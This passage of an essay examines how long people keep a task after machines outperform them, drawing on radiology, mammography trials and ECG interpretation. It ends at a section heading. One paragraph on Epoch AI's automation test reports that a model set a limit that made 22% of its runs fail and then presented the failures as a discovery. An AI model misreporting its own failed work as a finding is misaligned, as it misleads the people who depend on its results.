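# How long people keep a task after machines do it better

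## What counts as outperforming and as leaving

Employers often go on paying people for a task long after a machine can do it better, in some lines of work for decades. Economists, physicians and historians of technology disagree about why. Reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, is a small-scale example. Software writes a provisional reading of most tracings, but commercial systems still require a physician's review. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues found that physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles left more than four in five of the 2023 readings in one large sample exactly as the software had worded them.

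"Outperforming" and "leaving" both need definitions before anyone can measure the lag between them. An unchanged software reading does not clearly show that the software has outperformed the physicians, since a physician may fail to correct a wrong reading. It is also unclear whether the physicians have left the task. They are still paid, but they may not have looked at the readings they didn't change.

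### Tasks, roles and occupations

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan. A role is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is everyone who holds that role. Machines take over tasks, but forecasts tend to count occupations, and the unit counted makes a large difference to the estimate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts how the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assessed 702 US occupations as wholes and reached a much-quoted figure of 47% at high risk of automation. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), studies that first break occupations into tasks often find less risk, because most roles include something the machine cannot do.

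Historical evidence so far supports the second method. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) explains that boarding-house keepers dropped out of the census for lack of demand, and telegraph operators because the telegraph became obsolete. This is some reassurance about occupations, but tasks can still disappear within an occupation that keeps its name.

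### Four dates

Take an invented machine that grades sawn timber for knots and cracks.

| Date | What happens | Year | Lag to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First win | The machine beats qualified graders in a controlled comparison for the first time | 1990 | 25 years |
| Field win | The machine beats them under ordinary working conditions | 2002 | 13 years |
| Redundancy point | Adding a grader to the machine no longer improves the result | 2009 | 6 years |
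| Exit | Sawmills no longer pay people to grade timber, apart from a small remnant | 2015 | – |

All three lags are correct, but a lag means little unless it is reported with the machine win it is counted from. Someone who thinks sawmills keep their graders out of sentiment will quote twenty-five years, while a mill owner will quote six. The dates can also fall in a different order. An owner who cares more about saving wages than about catching knots might drop the graders in 2005, while they were still improving the result.

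The date of a machine's first win depends on which human players count as qualified. In limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, a University of Alberta program called Loki played better than average in 1997. According to the chronology in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the university's Polaris, which dates from 2007, lost narrowly to two professionals but beat a team of six, and its Cepheus became unbeatable in 2015, 18 years after Loki. A measure of how long people keep a task after machines do it better should compare machines with the people who would otherwise be paid to do it. That suggests using Polaris, which played professionals, although poker professionals are an unusual workforce.

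Whether a machine outperforms people depends on the standard set for the work as much as on whom the machine is compared with. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade the output of 41 language models on thousands of text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. The graders judged 60% of the outputs usable without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. Only the last figure measures outperformance. The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between them shows that a machine that can do a job may not do it better than a person.

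Finding when the redundancy point occurs requires a more demanding experiment, which measures the person alone, the machine alone and the two deciding together as a mixed team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 tested the machine alone. Mixed teams beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner was better alone.

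*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same three researchers, found that teams gained when the person was the stronger partner and lost when the machine was. If that held everywhere, the redundancy point would arrive at the same time as the field win. It probably does not, because results varied enormously between experiments, and the 2026 analysis found that teams did better when person and machine took different sub-tasks.

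### Measuring who is better

Many of these tasks require a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. A false positive is a yes when the correct answer is no, and a false negative is a no when the correct answer is yes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of sensitivity, the share of real cases that a reader catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that the reader correctly clears. If a person and a machine each read the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show disease, sensitivity is the share of those 100 that each identifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of the other 900 that each identifies as disease-free.

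| | Cases caught | Cases missed (false negatives) | False alarms (false positives) | Correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 95% |
| Machine | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 90% | 90% |

The machine catches ten more cases than the person but raises 45 more false alarms. It outperforms the person only if a missed case does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Measured by accuracy alone, it does worse, with 900 scans right to the person's 935.

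Part of such a difference may come only from the choice of cutoff. Most of these machines produce a score, and somebody chooses the cutoff above which it counts as an alarm. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a measure used to decide who needs a prostate biopsy. With the cutoff at 0.08, it caught 98% of significant cancers but cleared only 16% of the men without one. At 0.15, it caught 72% and cleared 57%. Researchers therefore often compare readers across all cutoffs at once, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A clean win at a single cutoff means doing better on sensitivity or specificity and no worse on the other.

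### Why a win can vanish in the field

The simplest reason is that researchers often include a higher share of diseased scans in a test set than a clinic would see, because they need enough cases to count. If the machine in the table kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 10 scans in 1,000 show disease, it would catch 9 cases and raise 99 false alarms for every 1,000 scans. One in twelve of its alarms would be real, compared with half in the test.

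Sensitivity and specificity can also fall on new patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that one image-reading program kept its sensitivity in a new group of older trauma patients (85% against 86%), but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, which means 30 false alarms for every 100 healthy patients instead of 6. Falls that large are not typical. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a comparison between data from the original source and data from elsewhere. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Another review, cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, found a substantial drop in almost a quarter of studies. So a machine's lead over people usually shrinks a little on new data and in a minority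 of cases disappears, and the original test can't be used to predict which will happen.

Current AI agents also misjudge how well their own solutions will handle cases unlike the examples they were given. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, agents built models for machines or regions absent from their examples. They predicted scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. On five other tasks, where the hidden cases resembled the examples, predicted and actual scores differed by at most about 3 points. The error comes from the difference between the field and the test, which a developer who has only the test cannot measure.

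Ordinary requests are also messier than test questions. In *RealSWE* (2026), all seven coding models solved fewer problems when the instructions were as sparse as those real users write. And a machine that succeeds half the time may set a record but still be useless to an employer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI can manage falls to roughly a quarter when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) assembles 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software as evidence that strong test scores often fail to turn into usefulness, but because the cases were chosen, they can't show how often this happens.

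Machine errors in the field do not show that people do better there, because people make mistakes there too. A comparison needs both error rates. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found about 39% of automatic readings wrong in 526 patients. The standard was the researchers' own careful analysis, so the figure does not show how often a busy doctor would have misread the same tracings.

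### How many people the work needs

Whatever the quality of the machine, a piece of accounting fixes the number of workers:

people needed = units of work × human time per unit

The number of people a task needs is the total hours of human work divided by the hours in one person's working year. Suppose a clinic reads 20,000 scans a year at 30 minutes each. That takes 10,000 hours, or five people working 2,000 hours each. A better machine then cuts the human time to 15 minutes per scan, and the price falls. If doctors respond by ordering 48,000 scans, the work takes 12,000 hours and the clinic needs six people. If they order only 30,000, it needs fewer than four.

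Bessen (2019) generalises this in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. If *A* is output per worker and *D(p)* is the amount customers buy at price *p*, employment is *L = D(p)/A*. In a competitive market the price falls in step with the rise in *A*, so each 1% gain in output per worker changes employment by about (*ε* − 1)%, where *ε* is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1%. Employment grows as long as *ε* is above 1. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed roughly three times the labour. Later, once most people had the cloth they needed, *ε* fell below 1. Employment of production workers in the broadwoven textile industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of trade.

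Head count is therefore a poor way to tell when people leave a task, because it can rise for decades while machines do more of each unit of work. Growth in demand can keep the head count up until human time per unit reaches zero. Reaching zero requires autonomous use, in which someone acts on a machine's output without anyone reviewing it first.

### Doing, checking and signing

Short of that, people can stay with a task in three ways. They can do it, reading the tracing from scratch. They can check the machine's interpretation, which clinicians call over-reading. Or they can sign for it, approving the output without examining it, which makes their role nominal. The job title may stay the same while half an hour of work shrinks to five minutes of checking and then to a few seconds of signing.

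It is hard to tell from records whether a physician checked a report or only signed it. Chiu and colleagues found changes in 31.3% of 159,630 ECG reports from 2011 to 2023, so somebody presumably examined those. The records don't show whether anyone examined the other 109,741. The share with changes fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, and they may well be right, but the share would also fall if physicians paid less attention. Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, which suggests that the rate of changes depends partly on the physician's habits.

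*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human "ceremonially" in the loop. The date of exit, though, depends on pay. A physician who signs without looking and collects the fee for a reading has not left, even if the machine is effectively working on its own.

### Unfinished cases

Physicians still collect that fee, so ECG reading has no exit date and we know only the minimum lag. Statisticians call such cases censored. They are common in medical studies, where a patient who is alive when the study closes is known only to have survived until then. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that censored times underestimate the true ones.

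Suppose people left one task 5 years after the field win, left another after 10, and are still doing a third after 26. Dropping the unfinished case gives an average lag of 7.5 years. Treating it as if it ended today gives almost 14, which is still too low. Survival methods avoid both mistakes by counting each year in which people could have left and did not, and they can also estimate a yearly exit rate across several tasks. These methods assume, as Clark and colleagues stress, that the censored (unfinished) cases have the same prospects as the rest, but tasks that the law reserves for people may not.

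### Six explanations and four disputes

In the framework that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes, firms shift tasks from people to machines as the machines improve or get cheaper. Taken literally, that leaves little room for a long lag after the redundancy point. Five of the six main explanations propose something that the framework leaves out, and the sixth defends it:

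1. A job is more than its main task, as in radiology.
2. Law and payment rules keep people in place, as in ECG reading.
3. Someone must answer for errors, as in the review of medical charts and legal documents.
4. People distrust machines, as with clinical formulas and driverless lifts.
5. Firms must first reorganise the work, as with telephone switchboards.
6. Competition removes people quickly wherever rivals can profit from the machine, as in securities trading, so a long lag is a sign of weak competition.

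These explanations disagree on four questions. Does a person still add anything to a machine that is already better, as many chess players believed? Do workers without legal protection, such as translators, leave sooner? How long has the lag lasted, and is it getting shorter? Will people keep overseeing AI once machines do that better too?

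## Radiology, and the view that a job is more than its main task

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Software began to outperform some of them at parts of that task around 2017, yet American hospitals now advertise thousands of radiologist jobs. Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that the software did better only on narrow tests. Most programs answer one question about one kind of image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and researchers choose the test images. Radiologists also diagnose rare conditions, read images from other hospitals' scanners and advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures with needles and catheters. Mousa says law and insurance also help keep radiologists employed, but these are separate explanations because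 they could preserve even a job that had only one task.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, adds a claim about the main task itself. In Knowable Magazine he imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans when radiologists find 90%, and says the radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed. How many depends on how much their misses overlap. If their misses were unrelated, the radiologist would catch 90% of the nodules the AI missed, and together they would find 99.5%. If the AI missed only nodules that radiologists also miss, the radiologist would add nothing. Langlotz's claim is therefore about the redundancy point, and experiments on mixed teams can check it. Mousa's argument could hold even if Langlotz is wrong about this.

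### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

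Hinton has since narrowed this claim. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. Bolt (2026) writes more bluntly, in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, that Hinton admitted his job predictions were wrong.

The forecast about image analysis has been more accurate than its reputation suggests. For some kinds of image, AI now matches or beats trained radiologists. But the advice to stop training radiologists followed only if reading images made up nearly the whole job and demand for reading didn't grow much. The advice was also risky. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed it, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in the early 2020s. Losing more than a thousand new radiologists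 a year would by now have left the country with perhaps 5,000 fewer, from a workforce of about 32,000.

### What CheXNet won

The best-known early win came in November 2017, when Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford released CheXNet, a neural network they had trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They had four radiologists and the network each mark 420 further X-rays for pneumonia, and scored them with a measure called F1:

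F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of real cases a reader flags, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. A perfect reader scores 1. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

That counts as a first win, but the evidence for it is weak. One of the four radiologists scored 0.442, higher than the network. The team also had no independent diagnosis to check the readings against, so it scored each reader on agreement with the others. Scores that low mainly reflect how much radiologists disagree about pneumonia on a single X-ray. The four radiologists also worked without the patient's history or a side view, which they would often have in practice.

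Critics also questioned the training data. Software had labeled the images by searching old written reports for the names of diseases, and when the Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked through the images, he found that many labels did not fit. These criticisms do not prove that CheXNet was worse than radiologists, but 2017 is a poor date to start measuring the lag, because nobody had yet shown that a machine did better than radiologists in clinical practice.

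### From one hospital to the next

Programs like CheXNet often lose accuracy on data from hospitals other than the ones they were trained on. Mousa reports falls of as much as 20 percentage points, and describes a pneumonia detector that did substantially worse at a second hospital than at the one whose X-rays it had learned from. Hospitals use different equipment and record their cases differently, and a network can learn those differences along with the signs of disease. The systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* put the average loss lower, at 6%.

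Developers also tend to leave out training images that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle, and to keep cases on which two or three experts agree. This over-represents the easiest cases, which doctors already read well. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image.

Mammography has the longest record of a laboratory success that failed in clinics. In the 1990s, trials suggested that radiologists found more breast cancers when a program marked suspicious spots for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved such software in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers studied 430,000 mammograms taken from 1998 to 2002 at 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. In those seven, doctors did 20% more biopsies but did not find more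 cancers. In a later review of ten trials of the software, using it led clinics to call more women back without detecting more cancers, whereas adding a second human reader caught more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

The number of AI products on the market is a poor measure of how much of a radiologist's work they can do. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and roughly three-quarters of them were for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. But stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of radiology models and only a minority of the scans that Americans have. To cover an ordinary day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs and know which one to use. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at a single hospital, so their results may not hold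 elsewhere.

### Jobs, pay and training places since 2016

The American radiology workforce has grown since Hinton spoke. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists rose by about 10% in ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31,960 in May 2023. *Radiologists*, an Arizona State University careers page, gives 32,450 jobs and projects 34,120 by 2035.

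Estimates of radiologists' pay differ widely. A survey by the medical website Medscape put the average at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist wages are the highest in these 10 cities* gives the official mean as $359,820. The official survey leaves out self-employed doctors and practice partners, who are often the best paid. It probably also includes trainees, since the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $79,760 in the 2023 figures. Either average is too high for an occupation that employers are trying to shed.

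RadBoard, a recruiting platform, found 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Some postings may advertise the same job, so there may be fewer vacancies than postings.

Training programmes are also expanding. They offered 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology in 2026, 5% more than the year before, though Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that fewer people applied. Interventional radiologists treat patients by steering instruments through the body with the help of live images. RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* counts 1,241 diagnostic places, up from 1,210 in 2025. That leaves 237 interventional places, up from 202, a rise of 17% compared with 3% for diagnostic places. The view would predict this faster growth in hands-on radiology, but an increase of 35 places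 is weak evidence for it.

Langlotz has been saying for nearly a decade that radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't. There is little sign of that. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used any AI, and there were so many jobs on offer that the rest were at little risk of being replaced.

### How much of the job is reading?

Mousa's central figure comes from a 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals, which found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and about 18% talking with colleagues. A reader of the essay objected, with some justification, that the 64% not spent on images includes meals, personal time, teaching and interventional procedures. A radiologist who neither teaches nor performs procedures presumably spends much more than 36% of the working day on images.

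Jeff Chang, co-founder of the software company Rad AI, puts the share of automatable work far higher. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), he says that reporting took up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day before tools like his. Chang has a commercial interest in that figure, and "reporting" may include much of the time spent looking at images as well as dictating. His company's product, which drafts the summary at the end of a report, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

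The choice between these figures greatly affects how much scan volume must grow for the number of radiologists to recover. If AI takes over a share *s* of their working time and the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans, the same volume needs only 1 − *s* times as many radiologists. The head count recovers once volume has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

| Share of time AI takes over | Radiologists needed per 100 now, at the same volume | Growth in volume that restores the head count |
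|---|---|---|
| 11% (one hour in nine) | 89 | 12.5% |
| 36% | 64 | 56% |
| 75% | 25 | 300% |

So having other tasks does not by itself protect a radiologist's job. If reading images was 36% of the work and AI took over all of it, hospitals could do without more than a third of their radiologists unless they ordered more scans or gave them other work. Herpfer expects doctors to spend the time they save on their other tasks. That is plausible where consultations are in short supply, but somebody still has to pay for the extra ones.

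Demand for imaging has grown fast enough to absorb large gains in productivity. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital systems, and at Vancouver General this raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Scans became more useful because results came faster. The median wait for an X-ray report on a patient sent home from an emergency department fell from 76 hours to 38. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, or about 6% a year. At that pace, demand would take two years to absorb the hour Rad AI saves, and just under eight to absorb a complete takeover of reading (36% of the work).

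Growth in demand for scans is a problem for the view that a job is more than its main task, because it explains the workforce figures without that view. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growth to an ageing population and wider insurance coverage. The number of radiologists could have grown even if they did nothing but read scans, just as the number of cotton-mill workers grew in the nineteenth century. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Nobody had forecast that image-reading software would replace these technologists, so their shortage seems to come from demand for scans or a lack of trainees. The shortage of radiologists may have the same causes.

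Time diaries would be better evidence, because if Mousa is right, radiologists who have good AI should spend less of the day on images and more on everything else. The 2012 study was done too early to show whether they do.

### Sweden's mammography trial

The best test so far of AI in the main task is MASAI, a randomised trial that Lund University ran in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. Half of the trial's 105,934 women got this standard reading. For the other half, an AI read each exam first and sorted it by risk. High-risk exams went to two radiologists, and low-risk exams went to one, who could see the AI's marks. The surgeon Robin Blackstone sets out the results in *AI Reads First* (2026).

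Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false alarms. The drop in readings implies that exams averaged a little over one reading instead of two, so the AI must have sent the great majority of exams to a single radiologist.

Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, so finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily good news. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, after a clear mammogram. A programme that was missing dangerous tumours would have more of them. In 2026 the researchers reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group over two years, a difference too small to rule out chance. They had set out to check that AI did not make things noticeably worse, and they could be confident that it had not.

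Counting interval cancers as misses, the standard readers caught 74 of every 100 cancers and the AI group caught 80. These figures can be combined:

| For every 100 cancers in the standard group | Found at screening | Found between screenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| AI first | 95 | 23 | 118 |

Screening found about 21 more cancers in the AI group, but only three fewer were diagnosed there in the two years afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would have surfaced later than that, or never. So the trial doesn't yet show how many women benefited from earlier diagnosis. The rise in sensitivity from 74% to 80% somewhat overstates the AI's benefit, because detecting harmless tumours also raises sensitivity, but the saving in labour doesn't depend on any of this.

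MASAI weakens one part of Mousa's case. The mammography software of the 1990s did worse than a second human reader, but in MASAI the AI replaced the second reader for most women with no measurable loss to the programme. Blackstone notes that the trial was limited to one site, one algorithm and one type of exam. The result matters for the number of radiologists mostly in countries where two of them read each mammogram. Sweden screens about a million women a year, so cutting readings by 44% would remove nearly 900,000. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each exam, and the Swedish rules would still require one.

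### Reading with no radiologist

A radiologist looked at every exam in MASAI. The next step would be to let the AI clear the low-risk exams alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes how Moshina and colleagues simulated this with 30,724 past exams from Norway's screening programme. If radiologists had seen only the exams the AI rated high-risk, they would have done about 70% less reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers they had caught at screening.

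An AI could make up for the 2.7% loss by flagging some of the cancers that human readers miss, which are about a quarter of all cancers by the Swedish count. But the Norwegian figures come from old exams on which nobody acted, and the experience of 1998 showed that this kind of result needs to be tested in a trial.

Normal chest X-rays are the other obvious candidate, because there are so many of them and a clear one needs no further description. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds nothing abnormal and passes the rest to a radiologist. This fits much of Mousa's argument, since the machine takes the simplest part of the task and people keep everything rare or doubtful. But people spend no time on the X-rays ChestLink reports, so growth in demand can't bring that work back.

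American regulators also allow autonomous software, but hold it to much stricter requirements than software that assists a doctor. The maker has to show that the program will reject images it can't handle. Regulators have allowed a few products, the most famous of which screens the retina for diabetic eye disease. A hospital that wants to use autonomous software on ordinary scans also has to find an insurer that will cover a diagnosis no physician has reviewed, and radiologists already have reason to fear lawsuits.

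### Is AI reaching the rest of the job?

The radiology software of 2017 could mark a spot on an image. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that generate preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses. By 2026, other systems draft reports, move urgent scans to the front of the queue, or propose next steps for the care team. Practices that use these systems have handed over parts of the radiologist's wider role, mostly the clerical parts. Langlotz thinks the time savings come from handing over this work. He told Imaging Technology News that detection programs can slow a radiologist down because somebody has to check which of their findings are real.

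William Boonn and Woojin Kim, two radiologists at the University of Pennsylvania, have started a company on roughly this plan, with AI doing the paperwork and people reading the images. Blackstone thinks they have it backwards. Radiologists miss something important in 3% to 4% of studies, a rate that has barely changed since 1949. At 4%, a radiologist who uses the time saved on paperwork to read 20,000 studies a year instead of 15,000 will miss something important in 800 of them instead of 600. Reading faster could also raise the error rate. When five experienced radiologists read abdominal scans at twice their normal speed, they missed major findings in 16 of 60 cases, compared with 6 at their normal speed.

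The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the other 4,800 patients, who get a correct reading sooner or get one at all. Blackstone's stronger point is that if machines are better at the reading and people are better at talking to patients, reserving the reading for people protects the main task and automates everything around it. That is close to the opposite of what Mousa describes.

Outside medicine, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested this argument on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it gave six models 11 of its tasks in October 2026, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the results against the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that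 if a human had handed in such work, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece. One model, running a pilot experiment, set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Both models in the title top Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so here too, systems that lead on narrow tests fall short of the job.

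This is limited evidence, because Epoch removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task, because a model now produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and the group has partly automated that step in its daily work. Machines will therefore keep failing the tasks that remain on the test, however much of the job they have taken over. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the standard on more tasks as it improves, and people to hand those tasks over.

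AI's scores on whole freelance projects are already rising. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI completes paid projects, in fields such as architecture and video, at least as well as the professional who did the original work. The best system's success rate has risen from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. AI still falls short on about five projects in six, but these are complete jobs with a client's brief and a deliverable, so narrow wins on chosen test questions can't explain the rise.

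The view explains the early years of AI in radiology well. CheXNet handled one of the hundreds of questions a radiologist faces, so no hospital could have dismissed anyone because of it. The view explains less about mammography screening, where the role is mostly reading. An AI has now done the work of a second reader there in a randomised trial, yet radiologists still look at every exam. American figures can't show how much the breadth of the job matters, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Those scans would therefore still need a radiologist even if reading were the whole job.

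## ECG reading, and the view that law and payment keep people in place

Medicare's requirement that a physician make the final read illustrates a wider explanation for the lag, that people keep a task because the rules require a person to do it. Licensing law treats interpreting a medical test as practicing medicine, regulators clear most software as an aid to a clinician, and insurers base their fee schedules on a doctor's work. A hospital that left the reading to a machine would save the doctor's time but lose the fee, however good the machine was. If this explanation is right, people should keep the task well past the redundancy point and give it up once the rules stop requiring them.

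ECG reading is a good test of the view that law and payment keep people in place. It is a narrow task, so the breadth of a cardiologist's job can't explain why cardiologists still do it, and attempts to automate it began in the 1950s.

### How a program reads a heartbeat

An ECG machine measures the small voltages that the heart produces at the skin. The standard version uses ten electrodes to derive twelve signals, called leads, which record the heart's activity from different angles. Each beat produces a small bump as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike as the lower chambers activate, and a broader bump as the lower chambers recover. Doctors look for signs of disease in the height, width and spacing of these waves.

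A traditional program samples the voltage, typically 500 times a second, finds where each wave starts and stops, and works out the heights, durations and gaps. It then classifies the tracing by applying rules to those numbers. A spike taller than 1.5 millivolts in one particular lead, for example, suggests a thickened left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber). Some programs calculate a probability for each diagnosis instead. Neural networks can learn without hand-written rules, from very large collections of tracings that doctors have labelled.

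### From Pipberger's laboratory to the bedside

Hubert Pipberger, a cardiologist at the Veterans Administration hospital in Washington, began automating ECG analysis in 1957. Macfarlane and Kennedy (2021) tell this history in *Automated ECG Interpretation*, partly from experience, since Macfarlane joined the University of Glasgow's ECG project as a student. Pipberger's program made the probabilities of all its diagnoses add up to 1, so when a patient developed a second disease, the program oddly lowered the probability of the first. Around 1971 Glasgow Royal Infirmary installed what its builders thought was the first hospital minicomputer for routine ECG interpretation. Two technicians ran it, and each tracing took about a minute.

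The early ECG programs were so unreliable that hospitals had to check their readings, whether or not a law required it. In the early 1970s Jim Bailey, of the US National Institutes of Health, took recordings sampled 1,000 times a second and split them into odd and even samples, which gave two almost identical copies of the same heartbeats. One program interpreted both copies similarly only 49.8% of the time, and another did so 79.7% of the time.

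The checker could be a technician instead of a physician, though. The Mayo Clinic was recording over 100,000 ECGs a year in the early 1970s, and Ralph Smith and colleagues there trained experienced technicians to check the reports produced by an early IBM program. The technicians eventually did this independently.

### Which win, and over whom?

By 1991 hospitals were using these programs widely, but nobody had compared them systematically with doctors. In *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer-programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms*, Willems, Abreulima and colleagues (1991) gave the same 1,220 cases to nine programs and eight cardiologists, and scored both against diagnoses that other doctors had made without the ECG. The median program got 69.7% right and the median cardiologist 76.3%. The programs detected 77.1% of heart attacks at the front of the heart and the cardiologists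 84.9%. The gap was wider for attacks on the underside, at 58.8% against 71.7%. The best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists, so a hospital with a good program and a mediocre cardiologist may have been close to a field win already.

A computer first outperformed a cardiologist six years later, in 1997, at diagnosing heart attacks. Bo Hedén and colleagues at Lund University trained and tested neural networks on 1,120 ECGs from patients with heart attacks and 10,452 from patients without. At a cutoff where the networks and an experienced cardiologist both correctly cleared 86.3% of the patients without heart attacks, the networks caught 10.5 percentage points more of the heart attacks. Counted from that study, the lag is 29 years so far, but one cardiologist is a very small sample of the profession.

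Machines are usually said to have overtaken cardiologists at reading heart rhythms in 2019, when Awni Hannun and colleagues published a network that sorts single-lead ECG recordings into 12 rhythm classes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, the network scored 0.837 on F1, the measure used for CheXNet, while the average cardiologist scored 0.780. When its specificity was set to the cardiologists' average, it was more sensitive than they were in every class.

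Cardiologists are also the hardest doctors for a program to outperform. *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* (Qayyum, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of another network on 12 rhythm classes, in which the network got 90% right, cardiologists 83%, emergency physicians 73% and internists 55%. A program that scored 75% would have done worse than the cardiologists but better than the emergency physicians and internists, who are more likely to be on duty at night.

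Test results also depend on what counts as the correct answer. Macfarlane and Kennedy describe a patient whose left ventricle is thickened but whose ECG looks normal. A program built on doctors' rules will call the tracing normal, as will a cardiologist, and both will miss the disease. A statistical program is more likely to detect it, but will score lower if the cardiologist's reading is the standard. Many researchers train and grade their networks on cardiologists' readings. On such tests, a machine can beat individual cardiologists but never the panel that supplied the answers.

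### DeepRhythmAI and the technicians

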